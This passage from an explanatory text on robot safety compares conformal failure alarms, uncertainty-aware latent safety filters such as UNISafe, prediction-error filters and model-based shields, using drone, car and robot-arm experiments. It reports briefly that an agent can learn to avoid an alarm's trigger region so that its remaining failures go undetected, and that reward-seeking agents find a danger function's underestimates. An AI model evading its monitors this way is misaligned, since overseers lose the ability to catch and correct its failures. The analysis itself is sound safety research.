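With 25 failures and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $r$ is the 24th-smallest distance. A new failure from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of distances, so the alarm misses at most 10 per cent of failures on average over possible data sets. The smallest miss rate that 25 failures can guarantee is $1/26$, or 3.8 per cent. The method does not limit false alarms, and a poor measure of distance produces many of them.

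The guarantee requires new failures to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Feldman and colleagues tested a change in the environment by moving the drones' starting positions, which changed which pillars they tended to hit. When the training flights included both groups of pillars, the miss rate stayed near its target of 5 per cent. When they included only one group, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions with the other group became more common.

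A change of policy can be even more damaging. If the agent learns to avoid the region that triggers the alarm, all its remaining failures happen outside that region, and the alarm catches none of them. The table shows the collision rates in a simulation with 50 flights per method.

| Policy | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Plans around the alarm region | 32% |
| Pays a penalty for entering it | 30% |
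| Switches to a recovery policy guided by a safety critic | 50% |
| Switches to a backup that follows earlier safe flights | 14% |

The drones that planned around the region tended to hit the corners of the obstacles instead. The safety critic predicted low risk throughout, probably because the recovery policy found unfamiliar actions whose danger the critic underestimated. The critic was adapted from Recovery RL and had only 25 unsafe examples, while the original had hundreds. The most successful method keeps the original policy until the alarm sounds, so the calibration stays valid until then, but this does not guarantee that the backup will succeed.

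### World models in unfamiliar situations

Latent safety filters learn their danger function from a world model's predictions, so they also learn its errors. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place, and a filter trained on such predictions learns that the area is harmless.

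Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement $u$. It then treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right. The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\,\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the learned margin to known failures and $\kappa$ is a constant. The filter learns its value function from this margin, so it also avoids states from which the robot could not help drifting into unfamiliar territory. Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter detects every unfamiliar situation.

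The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with no failures in the training data, the filter correctly classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43 per cent.

In a larger test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 different positions.

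| Filter | Failed | Did not finish | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had half as many failures as the ordinary filter but intervened five times as often. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation and that disagreement between separate networks may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty.

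### When all the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, constructed a failure that UNISafe does not detect. A simulated car learned to avoid obstacles on normal ground and then entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the normal dynamics, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car crashed.

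The car also crashed when it used the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). This filter becomes more cautious when its critic's estimate differs from the value that the Bellman equation implies. Here both values came from the same wrong world model, so the difference between them did not indicate a problem for several steps after the car entered the zone.

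Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. The size of the difference is the prediction error $e_t$. The filter computes a radius $q$ from recent errors, which grows after an error exceeds it and shrinks when predictions are good. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. In the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the safety value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

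The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded movements under normal conditions, with a sudden throw, and with delayed camera images. UNISafe prevented many failures after the sudden throw, which its networks classified as unfamiliar. With delayed images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds instead of 18, still fast enough for 15 decisions per second.

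In a simulated task with an arm and a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often stalled. The new method completed the task more often.

The theorem behind the radius offers less than these results suggest. With the settings of the simulated arm and $T$ steps, it limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius to

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

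with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In an episode of 100 steps, the error could exceed the radius on 47 of them. The theorem also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene.

The method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. A car that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 28 metres from 15 m/s. If ice that begins 20 metres from a wall raises the car's speed from 10 to 15 m/s, the car can no longer stop before the wall when the first prediction error appears.

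### Comparing the two kinds of error

Errors are easier to look for in a model than in a danger function, because a model's assumptions are written down. An engineer can test in an empty car park whether a car's brakes slow it at 4 m/s², without crashing it. A danger function's assumptions are spread over the parameters of a network, and engineers can find errors only by testing examples. But even with a model, engineers can check only the assumptions they know they have made, and the designer of the Pac-Man shield had no reason to check the coins.

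Shields and danger functions also err in different directions. As long as the real environment lies within the model's bounds, setting them too wide can only make a shield too cautious. If the environment falls outside them, the shield can approve a fatal action without warning. A danger function can overestimate or underestimate danger even in familiar conditions, and an agent seeking reward tends to find the underestimates. Changed conditions can also cause false alarms. Ju and colleagues found that when a walking robot faced rough ground and stronger pushes, a version of their critic that relied on a fixed dynamics model made needless corrections. A version that judged the state and action directly was more robust.

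A known error in a model is usually easy to fix. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s² on ice, the engineer changes one number and recomputes the safe set, and the proof then covers every state again. Adding a feature to the model takes more work. Correcting a danger function requires new examples of failure, and retraining can change its estimates elsewhere. The new policy may also fail in new ways, so the engineer has to recalibrate the alarm.

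The best argument for a danger function is that it can correct errors whose cause nobody has identified. If delivery robots keep crashing near a loading bay, a network trained on their camera images may learn to recognise the wet floor before any engineer suspects it. A shield without floor conditions in its model would keep allowing the same route until somebody found the cause. Engineers could then correct the model without needing another crash, which is the best argument for using one.
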